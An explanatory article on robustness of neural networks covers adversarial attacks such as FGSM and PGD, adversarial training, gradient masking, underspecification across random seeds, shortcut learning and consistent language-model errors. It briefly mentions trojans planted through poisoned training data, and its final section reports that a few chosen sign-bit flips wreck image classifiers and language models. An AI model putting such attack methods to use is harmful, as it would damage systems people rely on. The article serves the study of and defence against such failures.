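# Whether robustness to perturbation hides latent failure modes in neural networks

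## What robustness measures and what it can leave out

Robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model stays correct when something disturbs the model or the data it receives. Engineers measure it by applying a chosen set of disturbances, called perturbations, and counting how often the output is still right. A neural network that withstands all of them may still fail badly under one that nobody tried. Its measured robustness may give some assurance about that untested case, or it may make the failure harder to find.

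### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In an image classifier, $x$ is a list of pixel values and the output is a label such as "cow". The function consists of layers, each of which uses its weights to combine numbers from earlier layers and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. The last layer gives one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

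Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training finds them with the help of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability and close to zero when it gives that label nearly all of it. The aim is a low average loss over $N$ labelled examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculation applied to the input gives $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Someone trying to fool the network can use this to decide how to change the image.

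A network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, the held-out test data. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same distribution, meaning that they contain the same kinds of image in the same proportions. Data met later often follows a different distribution, which is called a distribution shift. It may come from a new hospital, another camera or a different season. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy task, telling stars from moons, to explain why testing on held-out data does not reveal the problems a shift can cause. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the other two. The held-out images follow the same pattern, so a rule based on position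 classifies them as well as a rule based on shape, and only images that break the pattern can show which rule the network has learned.

### Perturbations and the set they come from

A perturbation $\delta$ can be added to a network's input, giving $f_\theta(x+\delta)$, to its weights, giving $f_{\theta+\delta}(x)$, or to its activations. For activations, the network is split into an early part $h$ and a late part $g$, and the output becomes $g(h(x)+\delta)$ instead of $g(h(x))$. An ablation, which removes or replaces a component's output, is a drastic perturbation of the activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb activations to train against failures for which nobody has yet found a triggering input. They note that some activation patterns cannot arise from any real input. An error that appears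 only under such a pattern may never occur in use.

Formally, a classifier is robust at an input $x$ with correct label $y$, with respect to a set of perturbations $S$, if

$$f_\theta(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S.$$

The definition is empty until someone specifies $S$. The standard choice is a norm ball, which contains all changes up to a size $\varepsilon$:

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

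The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any pixel value. Under $\ell_2$ it is the Euclidean length, and under $\ell_1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes. A common setting for small colour images is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Every pixel value may then shift at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and people often cannot see the difference.

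The ball is a rough approximation of "looks the same to a person". Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels hardly alters how it looks, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the choice of $S$ the first step of any robustness claim and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

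### Average case and worst case

Even with $S$ fixed, there are two quite different things to ask. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, contrast a search for the most damaging perturbation in the ball with an estimate of how likely a damaging one is. Average-case robustness at $x$ is a probability,

$$A(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim r}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

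where $r$ is a distribution over $S$, for instance uniform random noise. Worst-case robustness is all or nothing: $W(x) = 1$ if the label is correct for every $\delta$ in $S$, and $W(x) = 0$ if a single one causes an error. Suppose a network errs on one millionth of the ball around some image. Then $A(x) = 0.999999$ and $W(x) = 0$, and a tester who draws a thousand random perturbations has about one chance in a thousand of noticing anything.

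In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose an intermediate measure, which counts an input as robust if at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations cause errors. They argue that worst-case training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy to rule out a few rare events. Which measure is appropriate depends on where the perturbations come from. The worst case matters more when an attacker chooses them than when a dirty lens causes them. Zhang and colleagues give roughly this reason for favouring the probabilistic measure in medical imaging.

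Averaging $W(x)$ over the test inputs gives the robust accuracy. Researchers can't test every point in the ball, so they run several strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. Mathematical verification can avoid this problem by proving that the label is constant throughout the ball, but Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, say that such proofs require a lot of computation and are usually limited to specific types of classifier.

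### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way of making one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

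The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ ball could raise it more.

Real losses curve, so a single long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

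$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the point back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. A careful tester runs PGD from many random starting points in the ball.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the loss on ordinary images with the loss on their FGSM versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as

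$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data distribution $D$. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice the program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and starts again with the next batch, so the perturbations always fit the current network. If the inner maximum really is small for an input, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the network there. That guarantee depends on the attack coming close to the true maximum, and it ends at the edge of $S$.

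### What counts as a latent failure

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses cows and camels to explain how a classifier can come to depend on the background. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and the camels on sand, the background predicts the label and may be easier to learn than the shape of the animal. In the extreme case, the classifier would go entirely by the average colour of the background. Adding random noise to every pixel would hardly ever change its labels, because the noise cancels out over thousands of pixels. Even a worst-case attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ would fail on most photographs, since turning green into the colour of sand takes much larger changes. Yet the classifier would label a cow on a beach "camel". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) illustrates the same problem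 with real photographs of cows on beaches, which recognition systems miss or label poorly.

The beach photographs belong to a latent failure mode. For a network with fixed weights, let $T$ be everything that the tests in use cover. A latent failure mode is a set of inputs or conditions $F$, none of them in $T$, on which the network errs at a high rate and for a common reason. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point when they compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works well on naturally occurring data. A starker example is a trojan, a fault that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data and that has no effect until a particular trigger appears in the input.

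Ordinary random error differs from a latent failure mode. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy on held-out data gets one image in twenty wrong, and if those images have nothing in common, no hidden rule explains the errors. The developers already know the error rate and can expect about the same rate on new data from the same distribution. They cannot use it to estimate how often the classifier will fail on the beach photographs.

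A latent failure also differs from one that later training creates. Suppose the developers continue training the classifier on new data and it begins to label goats as cows. They can run the same photographs through a saved copy of the earlier network. If that copy labels them correctly, the further training introduced the fault. Such a failure can still be latent in the new network if the developers repeat only their old tests.

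### Four things that "robustness hides failure" can mean

People who make this claim do not always mean the same thing by it, and evidence for one version does little for the others.

People who say that robustness hides failures often mean only that the tests miss the inputs on which the network fails, as with the cow classifier. Those inputs may lie outside $S$, or in a part of $S$ so small that random draws miss it. In either case the robustness score is accurate, but it is a mistake to treat it as assurance about inputs the tests didn't cover. Underspecification, the fact that one training procedure can return many models with equal test scores and different behaviour elsewhere, makes that mistake riskier. To establish this version of the claim, one needs only a systematic failure, on unchanged weights, that the tests left out, and doesn't have to show that robustness caused it.

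A stronger claim is that the source of the robustness disables the test. FGSM and PGD work only if the gradient points towards inputs with a higher loss. When a defence makes the gradient uninformative, these attacks fail even though the errors remain inside $S$. This is called gradient masking. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the resulting sense of robustness as "false", and say that true robustness requires moving the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, further from the data. Ablation tests could fail in a similar way if other components compensate for the one the tester removes. Evidence that a test was disabled has to come from a second test that finds errors within the same $S$ without depending on whatever the first test lost.

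The claim can also be that making a network robust in one respect makes it fail worse in another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that adversarial training against one norm may not improve robustness under another, but that doesn't mean the training made robustness under the other norm worse. Casper and colleagues warn that robustness training can make other failures worse. Showing this requires comparing networks that differ in the robustness training and in as little else as possible, because a list of failures found in the robust network alone doesn't show whether the training made them worse.

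The remaining version concerns change over time. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, argues that a system which corrects its components' errors also weakens the pressure on those components to work well, so they decay. He calls this the paradox of robustness. In his clearest example, once a disk array holds enough redundant data to survive the loss of one disk, designers can choose cheaper disks that fail more often. Frank considers the logic compelling but admits that convincing examples in biology are hard to find. Something similar could plausibly happen in training. If one part of a network compensates for another's mistakes, those mistakes barely raise the loss, so the gradient for the weights responsible is close to zero and training does little to correct them. A single measurement of a finished network cannot show whether this happens. One would have to test the component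 on its own as training proceeds, both with and without the part that compensates for it.

### The case that robustness is a good sign

Many researchers would expect the opposite, that a robust network has usually learned better features. A feature is a pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well but are brittle and mean nothing to a human. If that is right, adversarial training pushes a network away from brittle patterns and towards ones that survive perturbation, which are more likely to be the ones people use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also suggests that adversarial training shifts a network towards more meaningful features, though it adds that attacks built on such a network transfer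 better to other networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list further support, including evidence that images designed to steer adversarially trained networks also influence human judgements.

This argument is a serious reason to expect fewer hidden faults in a robust network, including faults that nobody tested for, but it is less clear how far it applies. Reznik and colleagues object that a partial overlap between networks and people would be enough to produce such effects, and Salvatore and colleagues see only limited agreement with human perception even in the most robust networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features and look more like blind spots of one set of weights. A feature can also survive small changes without having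 anything to do with the animal. Grass predicts cows, people recognise it at a glance, and no perturbation of 8 steps in 255 will remove it from a photograph, so adversarial training with perturbations up to that size does little to stop the cow classifier from using it.

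## Models with equal test scores and different hidden failures

The cow classifier came to rely on grass, but it might instead have learned the animal's shape from the same photographs. If both rules fit the photographs equally well, developers cannot use the held-out score to tell the two networks apart, and which one they get depends on chance in the training run.

### How training leaves the choice open

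A training run starts with random weights and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Developers keep the trained network if it scores high enough on held-out data. If they retrain with only the seed changed, they usually get a network with different weights and almost the same score. This is called underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found it in every application they tested in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

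Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a network $f$ on new data from the training distribution, and $R_{\min}$ the lowest value the procedure can reach. The tied networks form the set

$$\mathcal{M} = \{f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a difference too small for the developers to care about. Selecting on the held-out score narrows the candidates to $\mathcal{M}$ and goes no further. Two members of $\mathcal{M}$ may treat a cow on a beach quite differently, and which of them comes out depends on the seed.

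The same thing happens in an epidemic model with only two adjustable numbers. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the first weeks of data determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta = 1.3$, $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.31$, $D = 100$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit those weeks equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 3 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 86 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

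They also analysed a simplified neural network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the second layer learns. Two networks with independently drawn first layers had practically the same error on ordinary data. But for each network, some small, constant shift of the inputs roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's. A tester who tried only the shift that harms the second network would conclude that the first was robust.

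### Failures that every retrained network shares

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on held-out data from the same source but fails under conditions that matter to the designers. Using a shortcut can raise the score on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that wasn't in the photograph, so a network that didn't use the ink would have scored worse. Every network trained for the best score should therefore learn to use the ink and fail on unmarked lesions. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, the shortcut doesn't improve the score, and retrained networks can differ in how much they depend on it.

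Retraining a few times with new seeds helps diagnose why a model fails. If the copies fail differently, the data didn't determine which solution the model learned. If they all fail alike, the shortcut may improve performance on the training data, or training may favour it every time for another reason, such as colour being easier to learn than shape. Similar results across seeds don't rule out underspecification, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their retraining experiments as a conservative indicator of it.

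The remedy also depends on the cause. When many networks have equal test scores, developers can require an extra property with little or no loss in performance. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Clinicians expect predicted survival never to rise as the cancer stage gets worse, other things being equal, but the unconstrained models violated this expectation. Training the models to meet such expectations removed the inconsistencies without compromising performance. By contrast, removing the ink from the skin photographs would lower the classifier's held-out score.

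### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks a required behaviour that ordinary held-out data leaves unexamined. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified test divides the ordinary test set by some feature, such as the patient's skin type, and compares accuracy between the groups. It needs no new images, but someone must have recorded the feature.

A shifted test measures a model's average accuracy on data from a different distribution than its training data. ImageNet-C, for example, contains test images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with blur, snow and other corruptions added. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

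In a contrastive test, the tester makes a specific change to a single input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, a sentence-similarity model should rate "a doctor is walking" as equally similar to "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The norm-ball tests in the previous section are also contrastive, since they compare an image with altered copies of itself. A contrastive test can link an error to one change, even when an average over a shifted data set might hide the error.

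### Networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a much larger network already trained on a far bigger collection of images, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) on ImageNet 30 times. These runs shared the same starting network but differed in their seeds and in how they initialised the new weights.

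| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The corruptions are at their highest intensity, and the standard deviations are in percentage points. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. But the copies lost 56 points on average, and with a standard deviation of 2.4, none can have come close to avoiding the loss. Underspecification explains why the loss differed from seed to seed, but most of the loss comes from some weakness common to all the copies.

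Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different labels to 51 per cent of the images. They disagreed on 25 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

A developer also could not have picked the best copy in advance. Ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy under each corruption, and the confidence intervals all included zero. The same was true of accuracy under one corruption and accuracy under another, so choosing the copy that is most accurate on pixelated images gives little assurance about its accuracy on blurred ones.

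A smaller medical example showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set (one-sided $p = 0.007$). Two of the networks assigned probabilities that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but the match differed markedly between them on the new one. Because the test used only ten networks and 287 images from the new camera, it shows that the spread exists but gives only a rough idea of its size.

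The seed can also determine how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The judgments of all 100 models correlated well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models had therefore learned the stereotype far more strongly than others, and their performance on the similarity task barely predicted which ones.

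### Networks trained to be different

Changing the seed finds only those members of $\mathcal{M}$ that training tends to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search for others on purpose. They train several networks at once on the same data and add a penalty for every pair,

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x), \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is zero when the two input gradients are at right angles. A small change to the image that strongly affects one network then leaves the other's output almost unchanged, so the two must be using different features. On its own, the penalty could produce networks that differ only in their response to meaningless pixel noise. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural images really vary.

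In one example from Teney and colleagues, three models that answer questions about pictures give identical answers on most of the training and validation data but rely on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, one cannot use ordinary accuracy to choose a model for shifted data.

Adding a shifted test to the selection does not fully solve this. It narrows $\mathcal{M}$ to the networks that also pass the new test, but these may still perform differently on the next one. A cow classifier that depended on the texture of grass and ignored its colour would do well on photographs from a drought, when the grass is yellow, but would still fail on photographs of cows on a beach. The weak correlations between corruptions in the ResNet-50 experiment suggest that this kind of accidental success is common.

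### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

There is a substantial reply to all this. Across many models and data sets, those that do better on ordinary test data also do better on shifted data, and the relation is often remarkably close. Miller and colleagues described it in 2021, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state it as

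$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model.}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches differences between accuracies close to 0 or 100 per cent. If $\epsilon$ is small and $a$ is positive, the models lie close to a rising line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Many researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice and that raising ordinary accuracy is the best way to prepare for a shift.

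The pattern is compatible with the seed experiments because it comes from models whose ordinary accuracy varies a lot. A 90 per cent model will probably beat a 70 per cent model on new data, but knowing this is little help in choosing among 50 networks that all score close to 75.9 per cent.

On some data, higher ordinary accuracy even goes with lower accuracy under shift. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied a tumour detection task in which the test slides come from a different hospital. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with several seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every pretrained network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only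 the versions with ten passes, the plot no longer showed this trade-off. It showed a vertical line of models with similar ordinary accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital, which is the usual sign of underspecification. Teney and colleagues think that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because they compared too narrow a selection of models. They found inverse correlations on four of five further data sets.

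Salaudeen and colleagues show that averaging over a whole test set can hide the reversal. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal findings in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on images from the original hospitals and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new images where the correlation was as low as possible, and found 55,000 images where it was −0.60. On this subset, about three quarters of the new data, models that were more accurate at the original hospitals tended to be less accurate. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

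A subset that an algorithm picked for having this property might show it only by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the selection. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the finding either. But the size of the subset varies greatly. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset had only 250 of 3,929 images.

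*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) attributes the rising line to the choice of test data, arguing that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a useful shortcut harmful. In a related result, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy under shift failed on data where subgroups carried strong misleading correlations. The reply is therefore good evidence about mild shifts but much weaker evidence about the cow classifier, whose shortcut helps with ordinary photographs and misleads on the beach.

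### Whether scale narrows the spread

In the table above, BiT varied less than the smaller ResNet-50 on pixelated images, but more under changed contrast and on ObjectNet. These results are mixed evidence on whether larger models learn the right rule whatever the seed.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that scale helps. They trained small language models with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models all failed, including some with perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. At the largest sizes, most runs succeeded. They saw something similar in real language models after replacing the last layers with random weights and training 80 copies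 on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Copies with 0.5 billion weights again split into two groups, one of which could hardly produce a valid answer. With 1.5 billion weights, every copy learned the format.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, but those of smaller models never did. The agreement was less reliable for infrequent words, which is a concern if hidden failures tend to involve unusual inputs.

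Models with similar scores can give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their individual answers agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

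Accuracy still varies between seeds in somewhat larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds at 1.3 billion weights, even when the training data is in the same order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed when fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights affected accuracy more than any change to the data or the training recipe. Other properties were stable, and the model wrote its reasoning in Greek under all three seeds. More fine-tuning data may reduce the variation slightly. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a weak negative correlation (−0.25) between the amount of data and the variance between seeds.

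As models get larger, repeated training runs seem to differ less on skills that larger models learn reliably, but this reduction seems smaller on rare inputs. Training a frontier model dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so how much the resulting models would differ under distribution shift remains largely unknown.

### Consistent errors in language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on many smaller data sets to make it a useful assistant. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn unintended patterns from these data sets. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Haiku could evidently add, but something about the question's form triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

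To check that the failures were not flukes, the researchers took the 45 worst prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. A tester who checked only whether the model behaved the same way after rewording would have called it robust, because it kept failing at a similar rate.

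The stability has limits. Haiku rejected the sum in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Adding Anthropic's published system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) also made such failures much rarer.

Some of these errors have a known cause. The training data of the open model Tülu 3 includes about 250 questions with false premises (for example, when James Watt invented the airplane), paired with answers that reject the premise. After training, the model denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In retraining experiments, Murray and colleagues reduced this error by removing such examples or by adding questions with true premises. They also found three other unintended patterns at all three sizes of Tülu 3 they tested (8, 70 and 405 billion weights), all fine-tuned on the same data. The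 shared data therefore seems a more likely cause of these patterns than the random seed.

More recent models still make consistent errors on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each made up of four slight variations on one task. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

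If its errors were random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get sixteen in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The higher figure means that the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The repeated errors are closer to latent failures, but a single-try score does not separate them from the occasional ones.

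Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so its error rates don't represent everyday use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 91 per cent of the families' original questions correctly. Among the twelve best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions, so success on three close variants did not guarantee success on the fourth. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant received 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together received 11. When models from three companies fail the same question, the random seed is unlikely to be the cause, and retraining any one of them with a new seed probably wouldn't remove the error.

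## Why surviving random damage says little about the worst case

Random tests can miss errors even within the range of perturbations they sample from. A random perturbation usually has to be much larger than the worst-case one to cause an error, and the gap grows with the number of values a perturbation can change.

### How far a random direction must go

Consider a linear classifier with two labels. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the $d$ numbers in the input $x$, and the sign of the score decides the label. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest way there runs along $w$, and its length is

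$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose a tester moves in a random direction instead, given by a vector $v$ of length 1. Only the part of the movement that runs along $w$ changes the score. With $u = w/\|w\|$, that part is $u \cdot v$ for each unit travelled, so the tester reaches the boundary after a distance of

$$t = \frac{r}{|u \cdot v|},$$

going forwards or backwards along the line. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, and a random draw favours no direction, so the square of $u \cdot v$ is $1/d$ on average. A typical size for $u \cdot v$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which gives

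$$t \approx r\sqrt{d}.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. If the nearest error is at $r = 0.5$, a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about $0.5 \times 55.4 \approx 28$ long to reach an error. About a third of random lines meet the boundary sooner, and those almost parallel to it meet it much further away.

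Gaussian noise with a total length of about 10 has a standard deviation of $10/55.4 = 0.18$ in every direction, including the direction towards the boundary. It causes an error only if it moves the image at least 0.5 in that direction. That is 2.77 standard deviations, which happens in about 0.3 per cent of draws. The label therefore stays correct 99.7 per cent of the time, even though the noise is twenty times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation. An attacker, however, can find that perturbation with a single calculation, because the gradient of the score is $w$.

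Even a limited search removes most of the protection. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers a tester who picks $m$ random directions and then looks for the shortest harmful combination of them, and proves that its length is about $r\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1 per cent of $d$, this length is only ten times $r$, or 5 for the small image.

### When the gap carries over to deep networks

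The decision boundary of a deep network can be curved. If it curves around the image, random directions reach it sooner and the gap narrows, but if it curves away, they may never reach it. Even slight curvature can add up, because the distance covered along a random direction is much longer than $r$.

Fawzi and colleagues therefore require the boundary between two labels to have low curvature. They take the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it, find the point where this ball is smallest, and define the curvature $\kappa$ as one divided by its radius. Their result carries over if

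$$\kappa \, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta} \cdot \frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and depends on $m$ and on the desired level of confidence. This is a strict condition. For a single random direction and the small image, the radius of the ball would have to be more than 15,000 times $r$.

Fawzi and colleagues could not measure $\kappa$ directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where the regions of three labels met. They also tested the prediction on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. With $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$, the shortest harmful perturbation was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. They did not test single random directions, for which the theorem's bounds are also much looser. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the boundary is close to the image and strongly curved in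 some slices, but usually appears far away in slices along random directions.

### Random and chosen damage to the weights

The same derivation applies to a network's weights, since they are also a long list of numbers. But damage to weights is often concentrated in a few bits, the zeros and ones that encode each weight. A cosmic ray or a faulty memory chip flips individual bits, and an attacker with access to the memory might also change only a few. Researchers therefore compare damage to randomly drawn weights with damage to weights they chose for their effect.

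Flipping a single random bit in a language model does limited harm on average. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in the weights or activations of three models and tested them on 13 sets of tasks. Average accuracy across the three models fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on mathematics and programming.

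Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, compared random and chosen flips of the sign bit, which turn a weight of 0.3 into −0.3. In many of the 48 ImageNet classifiers they tested, up to 100,000 random flips caused no consistent loss of accuracy. Two chosen flips removed 99.8 per cent of the accuracy of ResNet-50, and ten cost 43 of the 48 networks more than 60 per cent of theirs. Larger networks were not clearly safer. Language models solving 50 mathematics problems showed the same contrast:

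| Model | Accuracy undamaged | After random sign flips | After chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% (27 flips) | 0% (2 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% (100 flips) | 4% (28 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% (100 flips) | 0% (17 flips) |

Some random damage is much worse than random sign flips. Many number formats have exponent bits, which set a number's order of magnitude, so flipping just one can make a weight enormous. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one random exponent flip reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. Tolerance of random sign flips is therefore no evidence that a network tolerates random flips in general.

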